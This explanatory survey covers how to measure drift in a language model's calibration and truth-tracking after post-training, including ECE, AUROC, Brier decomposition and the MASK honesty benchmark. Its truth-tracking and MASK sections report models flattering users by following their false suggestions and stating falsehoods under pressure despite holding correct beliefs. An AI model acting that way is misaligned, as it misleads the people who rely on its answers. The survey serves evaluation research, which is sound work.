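# Detecting Drift in a Language Model's Calibration and Truth-Tracking Relative to Its Pretrained Baseline

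## What is compared, and where the question came from

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The later training can change the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how closely its answers follow the facts. These are examples of epistemic properties, which relate a model's confidence, beliefs or statements to the truth. Drift is a change in an epistemic property that exceeds measurement noise. It can be in either direction, and a model may well become more truthful and worse calibrated at once. Testers look for drift by asking the model the same questions before and after the later training.

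### From base model to deployed model

In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as pretrained this way on public data, such as internet text, and on data that OpenAI licensed. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model, and it continues whatever document it is given. If it is given only a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as an exam paper would, so testers write the question into a document whose natural continuation is an answer.

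Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict examples of good answers, so the task is still prediction but the text is new. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for GPT-4, uses people's judgments of the model's answers to train it toward the kind they prefer. OpenAI also used automatic classifiers to give GPT-4 an extra reward for refusing dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR) has driven much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and coding. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) analyzes the simplest version of RLVR, in which a final answer earns 1 if it matches the correct one and 0 if it does not.

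These objectives treat probabilities differently. A model that learns by prediction does best when its probabilities match real frequencies. If the next word is "yes" seven times in ten, the best prediction is 70%. Rewarding right answers does not encourage this match. Sullivan and Koller note, in a proof about something else, that the policy that earns the most reward puts all its probability on the single most likely answer. Read as confidence, that means 100% on every answer, however uncertain. Real training runs may stay far from that limit, but it is a reason to expect overconfidence.

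The deployed model is the post-trained model as users interact with it, including the chat template (the fixed markup that presents text to the model as a conversation) and settings such as the randomness of its answers. One product name can cover several deployed models. For example, OpenAI's report shows answers from an early and a later GPT-4 side by side, and the two versions give opposite answers to some requests.

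A baseline consists of a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at some point in training) and the prompts, questions, answer format and confidence measure used to test it. Papers are not always precise about the checkpoint. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a study of error detection, calls its reference model a "pre-trained checkpoint", but that model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had already been through instruction training. Changes measured against it are real, but they start from an instruction-trained model rather than from the end of pretraining.

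### Confidence, calibration and truth-tracking

Suppose a mechanic diagnoses cars over the phone. She tells each caller the likely fault and states her confidence as a percentage. She is well calibrated if she is right about seven times in ten when she says "70%", and likewise for her other percentages. A trainee who is right far less often can be just as well calibrated if his confidence is lower to match. Calibration alone doesn't make a diagnosis useful. If seven in ten breakdowns in town are dead batteries, a mechanic who tells every caller "battery, 70%" is perfectly calibrated, but her answer doesn't help callers decide what to do. She lacks discrimination, the ability to be surer when she is right than when she is wrong.

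Truth-tracking concerns what makes her change her diagnosis. She is tracking the truth if she changes it because the caller describes a new noise, but not if she changes it because the caller clearly hopes for a cheap repair, even when the cheap repair is the right one. For a language model, the equivalent of the hopeful caller is a user who states an opinion before asking a question.

The mechanic states one number, but a language model's confidence can be measured in several ways. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish three: the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, the confidence it states in words when asked, and behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. They warn that a model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. The early findings about calibration rest mostly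 on token probabilities, but users of a chat product see only the text.

### The findings of 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models at the AI company Anthropic in four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave the models questions with lettered options and recorded the probability assigned to each letter. The questions came from sources including BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The largest models' probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct, and calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much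 worse, because even the largest model was biased against that option.

They then tested whether a model can judge its own answers. The model wrote an answer, and the researchers showed it that answer again and measured the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". Without examples in the prompt, the results were poor, and most probabilities were near 50%. With twenty examples, the probabilities were reasonably calibrated, and answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

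In a further experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The training target was the share of thirty sampled answers that were correct. After training on trivia, the predictor separated trivia questions the model could answer from ones it could not with an AUROC of 0.864, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a story-completion task, its AUROC was 0.606. Pretrained models had real information about their own accuracy, but extracting it required the right format, examples, or extra training, and the trained predictor generalized poorly to new subjects.

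The same researchers also ran what they called a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor, which did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Temperature is a single number that sharpens a model's probabilities or spreads them out. Setting it to 2.5, which spreads them out, largely fixed the calibration on three different evaluations. Adjusting the temperature can't restore knowledge that training has removed, so RLHF seems mainly to have exaggerated that model's confidence and left the underlying information fairly intact. Kadavath and colleagues added that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature would not fix.

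The following year, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* plotted confidence against accuracy on a subset of MMLU for the model before and after post-training. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model.

In the same report, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so post-training did not appear to have made the model worse at picking right answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell true statements from tempting falsehoods such as common sayings, the base model was only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model was much better. Some of that gain may be spurious, because OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA material. The same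 round of post-training thus appears to have worsened calibration and improved truthfulness, and a single score for "honesty" would have hidden both changes.

The GPT-4 plots are weak evidence about language models in general because they cover only one model, one question format and one kind of confidence. OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training method and how it built the training data, so no outsider could trace the change to a particular step. Later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 stated its confidence in words, the figures it gave were substantially better calibrated than its own probabilities, even after a temperature correction. So some of the calibration that the plots showed as lost could still be recovered by asking the model for its confidence. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

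### The argument from neglect

It is hard to tell from what developers publish whether newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the openly documented OLMo 3. For every release, the reports give results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no measure of calibration. They describe the review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

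They think the failure to report calibration is also part of the cause. They argue that training improves what developers measure, and since developers do not measure calibration, each round of training can worsen it while raising the headline score. Scoring rules add to the problem. They cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who pointed out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule a blind guess can raise the score but never lower it, so a developer who tunes a model for the leaderboard is tuning it to guess with assurance. They propose adding a column for calibration to the results table, which is a modest change because most existing benchmarks already yield a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer.

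The point about incentives is persuasive, but this is a position paper without new experiments. Its main observation is that nine reports leave calibration out, so those reports can't show that calibration is getting worse. Neglect also better explains why a fault goes uncorrected than why it appears. Explaining why it appears requires looking at the training objectives and at the conversational format, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also blame, because instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user.

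### Other things that change

Researchers use the word "drift" for several changes that have little to do with calibration or truth. The most familiar is a change in disposition, meaning what a model is inclined to do. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, the early GPT-4 in OpenAI's report refused, saying it should not help people obtain harmful products, while the later version answered. The model's stored knowledge of cigarette prices need not have changed. Such shifts can still spoil a comparison of calibration or truth-tracking, because a refused question leaves no answer to score. If a new version declines the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the questions it does answer rises even if it has learned nothing.

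The chain of thought that many current models write before they answer can also change. Sullivan and Koller study how this text turns strange under RLVR, with odd grammar, private vocabulary and words that shift their meaning. In their example, a small Llama model working on a school arithmetic problem confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. They prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on such language drift, because the reward depends only on the final answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning does set one. The proof does not show how much drift occurs in practice, which their experiments tie to tasks that the base model could not already do. They define drift relative to human language, an ideal distribution that they do not try to compute. A model can move far from it while its answers become more accurate, but the drift makes it harder to learn from the chain of thought what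 the model takes to be true.

Drift can also mean that the world has changed while the model has not. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) calls a fact drifted when its correct answer has changed since a model's training data ended. For example, when asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and put them to six instruction-tuned models. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could identify the outdated facts, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95. Methods based on the models' uncertainty scored close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.57. This suggests that models usually state outdated facts as confidently as current ones.

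If the correct answers to test questions change over time, a model's measured calibration can decline from one year to the next even though the model hasn't changed. A post-trained model may also beat its base model on questions about current events only because it was trained on newer facts. GPT-4's pretraining data mostly ended in September 2021, for example, but OpenAI notes that both the pretraining and the post-training data contained a little newer material. Questions with stable answers avoid both problems. Elbadry and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show whether post-training alters the signal they found.

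### Methods from several trades

No agreed procedure exists for measuring epistemic drift against a pretrained baseline. The usable methods come from several lines of work, most of which had another purpose.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained descendant without altering either model. The aim is to improve calibration, and the size of the original discrepancy is a means to that end. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) examines whether a confidence estimate stays calibrated from checkpoint to checkpoint as the model's knowledge changes. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests how far supervised fine-tuning disturbs the scores that people use to decide which outputs to trust.

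Other researchers want to explain what training does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) starts from a theory of when base models should be calibrated and tests it on a base model, a fine-tuned version of that model, and the fine-tuned version after preference training. This comparison is close to a drift measurement, but its purpose was to test a prediction about training objectives. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) investigates the chat format as a possible cause of overconfidence. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on the same texts to separate what a model represents internally from how it uses that to produce an answer.

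Another tool comes from work on forgetting. According to Sullivan and Koller, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model has forgotten by the KL divergence between it and its base model, which is a measure of how far apart the two models' probabilities are for the same prompts. This is easy to apply because it needs no answer key, but without one it can't distinguish a model that has unlearned a fact from one that has corrected a mistake.

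## Calibration, and how to score a change in it

A model is calibrated if P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p, meaning that among the answers it gives with confidence p, the share that are right is p. The definition applies to sets of answers, because a single answer given with confidence 0.7 is either right or wrong, so the confidence is off by 0.3 if the answer is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong.

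On a multiple-choice question, a model spreads its probability over all the options. The most common definition of calibration covers only the option the model ranks highest, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) also describes stricter definitions that require every option's probability to be right. Under the most common definition, a change in how the model divides the remaining probability goes unnoticed, which could matter to a doctor who has to rule out the second most likely diagnosis.

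To check calibration, testers group answers with similar confidence into bins and plot each bin's share of right answers against its average confidence. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident model's lie below it. Many metrics summarize the diagram in one number, and Lane's review covers 82 of them. Measuring drift requires only a few, but the most popular one can completely miss a serious change.

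### Three models and a thousand questions

Suppose a base model answers 1,000 questions. It gives confidence 0.8 on 500 of them and gets 400 right, and it gives 0.4 on the other 500 and gets 200 right. Two post-trained versions answer the same questions, and both still get 60% right overall. Model A gives confidence 0.6 on everything. Model B is right as often as the base model on each set of 500, but it gives 0.95 where the base model gave 0.8, and 0.75 where the base model gave 0.4.

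In the expected calibration error (ECE), each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy counts in proportion to the bin's size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, aₖ is the share of those that are right and cₖ is their average confidence. The base model has an ECE of 0. Model B's gaps are 0.15 and 0.35, so its ECE is 0.25. Model A has one bin, with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 60%, so its ECE is 0, the same as the base model's. By this measure Model A hasn't drifted, but users can no longer use its confidence to choose which answers to double-check, as they could with the answers the base model gave at 0.4 confidence.

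Model A has lost discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Two thirds of the base model's right answers have confidence 0.8, and three quarters of its wrong answers have confidence 0.4. In a random pair, the right answer therefore has higher confidence half the time and ties five times in twelve, which gives an AUROC of about 0.71. Model A's AUROC is 0.5, the value for random guessing. Model B's is still 0.71 because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, which Model B has kept. So ECE detects only the damage to Model B, and AUROC detects only the damage to Model A.

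### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score reacts to both kinds of damage. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i and yᵢ is the answer's correctness. Lower scores are better. The base model scores 0.20, Model A 0.24 and Model B 0.2725.

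Weather forecasters have long split this score into three parts, following a 1973 paper by Murphy. With ā for overall accuracy, and assuming that all answers in a bin have the same confidence, the parts are:

- Calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − cₖ)²
- Resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − ā)²
- Base-rate uncertainty = ā × (1 − ā)

The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus base-rate uncertainty. Calibration error is close to ECE, but it squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across bins, and it is 0 if confidence is unrelated to whether answers are right. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when the model is right half the time.

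| | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.2725 |
| Calibration error (Brier part) | 0 | 0 | 0.0725 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the same parts can be found by comparing scores. The calibration error is the amount by which the score improves when every confidence is replaced with the actual hit rate of its bin. The resolution is the gap between that corrected score and the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall accuracy.

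For Model B, the procedure changes 0.95 back to 0.8 and 0.75 back to 0.4, and the score returns to 0.20, because only the confidence labels were wrong. Relabeling can't help Model A, because its confidence no longer separates the two halves. Yet Model A has the better total Brier score, so someone who saw only the totals would choose the model that had lost information over the one that had only become overconfident. This is a good reason to publish the components of the score along with the total.

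### Why ECE can be gamed

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, call a rule proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model states x, the expected penalty is

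q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when x equals q. The logarithmic score, which penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is strictly proper too. Pretraining minimizes a penalty of this kind on each token.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, the true chances were 0.8 and 0.4, and Model A stated neither, but it still got the best possible ECE. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the same trick on a real image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and then used that one number as its confidence on 40,000 others. Its ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, only got it down to 0.026. But the trick raised the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275, while temperature scaling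 lowered it slightly. (Their Brier score covers the probabilities of all the image classes, and the trick also flattened the ones the classifier did not pick, so part of the rise comes from there.)

Accuracy stayed at 85.14% throughout, so reporting only accuracy and ECE would have made the trick look like an improvement. Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential calibration papers focus on just those two numbers. They recommend always reporting an error derived from a proper scoring rule as well. Their advice was about methods that claim to improve calibration, but it also applies to drift, since post-training could unintentionally flatten a model's confidence.

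### Bins and sample size

The three models use only one or two confidence values each, so each value can have its own bin. Real token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so the tester has to choose the bin boundaries. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for the same 92 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different.

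Small samples inflate ECE for well-calibrated models. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins, and its ECE was consistently large. If those answers were spread evenly, each bin would hold about 13. At confidence 0.7, roughly nine of the 13 should be right, but seven or eleven would not be surprising, and either would put a gap of about 0.15 into the sum. Because ECE takes absolute values, a chance shortfall in one bin can't cancel a chance surplus in another.

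With unlimited data, any error in a binned ECE can only make it too low instead, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased results than bins of equal width. Equal-width bins seem especially unsuitable for a post-trained model that is nearly always very confident, since most of its answers would fall into the top bin.

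Roelofs and colleagues also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. If the base model is well calibrated and the post-trained model isn't, chance inflates the base model's ECE more, so the difference between the two ECEs understates the drift. Testing both models on the same questions does not remove this bias. They recommend two better estimators. One subtracts an estimate of the bias from each bin and does better on well-calibrated models. The other uses as many bins as it can without accuracy falling from one bin to the next more confident one, and does better on miscalibrated models.

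Dimitriadis and colleagues use a similar idea to avoid having to choose bins. Their method sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighboring groups until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It then takes the same score differences as Siegert, so the parts always add up to the total. The parts may not add up with ordinary bins, because the calculation replaces each confidence with its bin's average.

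Both methods assume that a model's true accuracy doesn't fall as its confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this for models trained by maximum likelihood, that is, trained to raise the probability of the observed data. Pretraining works that way, but reinforcement learning doesn't, so the assumption is less justified for the deployed model than for its base.

Narrower bins can also distort the Brier parts. If every answer has its own bin, every hit rate is 0 or 1, and any model's resolution looks perfect. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the split generally overstates how good the scores would be after recalibration. The total Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no bins.

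### What smooth ECE changes

A training step that changes confidence by only 0.01 can make ECE much worse and AUROC much better while barely changing the Brier score. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.5 on every answer and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. Training then raises its confidence to 0.51 on the right answers and lowers it to 0.49 on the wrong ones. If a bin edge lies at 0.5, ECE jumps to 0.49, because one bin is now always right and the other always wrong. AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1, and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.24. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyzes these jumps in ECE mathematically.

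Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a weighted average. At each confidence level t, they average the signed errors (correctness minus confidence) of all the answers, weighted by a bell curve centered on t. They then add up the absolute values of these averages over all levels, giving more weight to levels with more answers. In the example above, the errors at 0.49 and 0.51 have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so smooth ECE is about 0.06.

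The width of the bell curve matters as much as the width of a bin, but the tester doesn't choose it. A wider curve always gives an equal or lower error, so there is exactly one width at which the error equals the width, and that value is the smooth ECE. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE is at least half the distance to calibration and at most twice its square root. The distance to calibration is the smallest average shift in confidence that would make the model perfectly calibrated. When they moved a nearly calibrated model's predictions by at most 0.05, ordinary ECE with 20 bins rose from 0.06 to 0.31, while smooth ECE stayed almost constant.

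Smooth ECE still needs a decent number of questions, and by Błasiok and Nakkiran's bound, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many. It also shares the weakness that Model A illustrates. Chidambaram and Ge computed smooth ECE for their constant-confidence trick, and it was as close to zero as ordinary ECE. When a model uses only a few distinct confidence values, Błasiok and Nakkiran themselves consider it reasonable to give each value its own bin. This applies to many stated percentages, which tend to be round numbers.

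### Four ways to read confidence

All these scores need a confidence for each answer, and there are at least four ways to get one.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. On a lettered question, the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. For a written answer, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the probability of the whole text, but this shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers often correct for length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a base model to correct its descendant's confidence, takes the plain average of the probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.41, the cube root is 0.74 and the average is 0.77. Two studies could therefore report very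 different calibration for the same answers because they used different formulas.

Sampling measures confidence in a meaning instead of a wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* samples many answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A second language model reduces each answer to a short form, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence, and that group's answer is graded as right or wrong. This share estimates the theoretical confidence, which is the total probability of every text with that meaning. With ten samples, the estimate can only be a multiple of 10%. The graded answer may also differ from the single answer a user gets.

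P(True), as in Kadavath and colleagues' test, is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. This is a second prediction, separate from answering the question, so a model could get better at answering without getting better at judging its answers.

A stated percentage is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, and it is available even when a developer doesn't publish token probabilities. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it mixes whether the model has information about its own uncertainty with whether it puts that information into words accurately. It also depends on how the prompt is phrased.

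Post-training can easily change one of these without changing the others. Suppose a base model answers the question about France in three different wordings, each a third of the time, and post-training teaches it to always reply with just "Paris". The probability of the full text rises from 0.33 to 1, but the share of samples that mean Paris stays at 1. Whole-text probability would therefore show a large rise in confidence, even though the model was just as sure of the capital before. Similarly, fine-tuning on examples that always end with "I'm 90% sure" could change every stated percentage while barely changing the probabilities of the answers themselves.

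Tan and colleagues compared several confidence measures and found that a model's ECE can depend heavily on which one is used. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an ECE of 0.17 with average token probability and 0.25 with P(True). Qwen2.5 7B Instruct showed the opposite pattern, with 0.34 for token probability and 0.21 for P(True). These are differences between measures on post-trained models, so they are not themselves drift, but they do mean that a model's ECE is not well defined unless the confidence measure is specified.

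The same results include a real case in which ECE misses a difference. For Olmo 2 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, P(True) and the stated percentage had almost the same ECE, 0.2055 and 0.2054, but their Brier scores were 0.239 and 0.272. The stated percentage may discriminate less well, or its calibration error may be concentrated in a few large gaps between confidence and accuracy, which squaring weights more heavily. AUROC or the three parts of the Brier score would help distinguish these explanations.

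### What a drift report needs

ECE can also change when confidence doesn't. Suppose the base model learns new facts in post-training, so that it is now right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.8 and 50% of the time when its confidence is 0.4. It is now underconfident, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, even though its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.18. If Model B gained the same ten points of accuracy in each half, its ECE would fall from 0.25 to 0.15, and it might look as though training had made it less confident. Both are real changes in calibration, but a developer who wanted to correct them would need to know that only accuracy had changed.

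The Brier score has a similar problem. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the score's base-rate uncertainty term falls from 0.24 to 0.09, which is enough to hide substantial new overconfidence in the total. An easier set of questions would have the same effect, so the base model and the deployed model should answer the same questions.

A drift report should therefore give accuracy and mean confidence for both models. The difference between accuracy and confidence shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and comparing the models shows which of the two measures has changed. The report should also give AUROC and the Brier score with its three parts. For calibration error, smooth ECE is the better choice when confidence varies continuously. If the report uses ordinary ECE, it should state the number and type of bins and keep them the same for both models. All of these figures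 depend on how confidence is measured, so a report that covers both token probabilities and stated percentages needs a full set for each.

Each figure also needs a margin of error. Lane notes that tests comparing the calibration of two models are much less common than tests of whether one model is calibrated, because it is hard to work out what differences chance alone would produce. Averages over a whole test can also be misleading if a model has become overconfident in law and underconfident in chemistry, since the two errors may cancel within a bin. Calculating the figures separately for each subject would reveal this, but the smaller samples would make the results noisier.

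## Truth-tracking: what a model takes to be true and what it says

Calibration scores count an answer as right or wrong regardless of why the model gave it. Suppose two models get the same questions right with the same confidence, but one relies on what it learned in training and the other agrees with whatever the user seems to think. Calibration scores would not distinguish them as long as the users in the test happened to be right.

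Truth-tracking depends on two links. The first connects the world to the model's beliefs, and it holds if the model takes Canberra to be Australia's capital because it is the capital. The second connects the model's beliefs to its statements, and it holds if the model says "Canberra" because it takes that to be true. Post-training can weaken either link. If the model answers "Sydney", a user can't tell whether it has lost the fact or still has it and says something else. Developers need to know which happened, because they would need better training data to fix lost knowledge but would have to change what the training rewards if the model is withholding what it knows.

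### Being right and tracking the truth

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), used the idea of tracking to separate knowing something from being right about it by luck. On his account, a person knows a statement p if four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. The person believes p.
3. If p were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If p were true, the person would believe it.

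Someone who looks at a clock stopped at twelve when it happens to be noon has a true belief about the time but fails the third condition, because the clock would also have shown noon at ten to twelve. The fourth condition covers slightly different circumstances in which p is still true. It rules out someone who believes a true news story but would have dropped the belief on seeing a false denial in the next day's paper.

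Nozick also required the person to use the same method in the imagined case as in the real one. A grandmother who sees that her grandson is healthy knows that he is, even if the family would have lied to her about an illness, because she would have noticed the illness by looking at him. The equivalent in testing a language model is to keep the prompt format and settings fixed and change only the thing under test. A tester can use Nozick's third and fourth conditions without accepting his account as a definition of knowledge, to which philosophers have raised counterexamples.

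A tester can't change which city is Australia's capital to see whether the model's answer changes too, but can vary something that should make no difference, such as the user's stated opinion. The tester asks for the capital three times: with no suggestion, after the user says they think it is Canberra, and after the user says they think it is Sydney. A model that tracks the truth answers "Canberra" each time, while a model that follows the user answers "Canberra" to the second version and "Sydney" to the third, so its second answer is right only because the user's suggestion was right.

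Suppose a base model gets 80% of such questions right whatever the user suggests, and its post-trained version gets 96% right after true suggestions and 64% after false ones. If half the suggestions are true, both models average 80%, so overall accuracy shows no drift. If all of them are true, the post-trained model looks much better. The two accuracies must therefore be reported separately, with the gap between them (0 points for the base model, 32 for the post-trained one) as the main measure. Researchers dispute how much of this gap already exists in base models, but a model with a large gap can reach the public, as happened in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for being too agreeable.

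Some movement toward the user's view may be reasonable, since a nurse who says she suspects measles has probably seen the patient. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing the suggestions at random and giving the user no credentials or reasons. Even then, a small shift in confidence isn't clearly a fault in either model. But a larger shift in the deployed model than in the base model is still worth reporting.

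If a model reasons before it answers, a user's hint can affect what it believes as well as what it says. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a write-up from a research fellowship at Anthropic, describes a test with two-option questions in which the false answer was easier to justify. When the user backed that answer without giving a reason, models did worse, and their reasoning was less likely to mention considerations favoring the other answer. The test did not examine the models' internal activity, so they may have registered those considerations without writing them down. But if the written reasoning shapes the conclusion, the model ends up with a worse belief and reports it faithfully.

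### Whether a model believes anything

One can object that a language model has no beliefs. "Canberra" may be a probable answer to one prompt about Australia's capital and "Sydney" to another, and on this view there is no fact about which one the model believes is the capital. The objection seems strongest for base models, which learn to continue texts by writers who contradict one another. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite Bergstrom and Ogbunu as holding that AI lacks beliefs in any meaningful sense, but reply that one can still study a model's "effective belief", meaning how it internally represents reality.

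Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, give a reason to think that language models have something like beliefs. A model that names Paris as the capital of France also uses that fact in other tasks, such as giving directions from the south of France to the capital. They acknowledge that the debate is unsettled. By their definition, a model believes an answer if it gives that answer when nothing pushes it to say otherwise and its replies to related questions are consistent.

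That definition is enough for a measurement. It treats a belief as a stable pattern in a model's answers and makes no claim about what, if anything, lies behind the pattern. It also allows for a model to have no belief on some questions. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so beliefs in this sense vary between models, and training might add or remove them. A comparison with a base model should therefore include the share of questions each model answers consistently.

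The definition doesn't settle every case. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* that a model which contradicts itself across two contexts may hold a different belief in each, neither of which is its "real" one. This is a practical problem for measuring drift, because the base and deployed models normally receive different prompt formats, which are different contexts.

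### Separating honesty from accuracy

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests the two links separately. It has 1,500 examples, 500 of them kept private to detect overfitting. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and includes two kinds of prompt. The pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by having it play a campaign staffer whom a voter asks about a broken promise. The belief prompts ask about the same fact neutrally.

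The tester asks the model the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two indirect questions. If the replies agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model, acting as a judge, then works out what value each reply gives to the proposition. A program compares the belief with the truth to measure accuracy, and compares the statement made under pressure with the belief to measure honesty. A model that sincerely repeats a false statistic is honest but inaccurate. If it believes the right figure but states a more convenient one, it is dishonest, though its belief still counts as accurate.

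Across 27 models from five families, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Among ten well-known models of early 2025, the share of examples on which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models are now old, so little can be inferred about current ones from their individual scores. The opposite signs of the two correlations are more informative, because they show that a test of factual accuracy can't replace a test of honesty. Ren and colleagues infer that honesty scores depend more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on what a model gains in pretraining, but they did not test this by comparing base models with the models fine-tuned from them.

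MASK's honesty score can mislead in a drift comparison because its denominator includes examples on which the model has no consistent belief. The score is 1 minus the share of all examples on which the model lies, and neither an evasive reply nor a missing belief counts as a lie, so a model that evades every pressured question would score 100%. Suppose a base model has consistent beliefs on 60% of the examples and contradicts them in 30% of those cases, while its post-trained version has consistent beliefs on 90% and contradicts them in 25%. The lie rate rises from 18% to 22.5%, although the model has become less likely to contradict a belief. In one further analysis, Ren and colleagues use a rate that leaves out the questions without a consistent belief, and a drift comparison should do the same.

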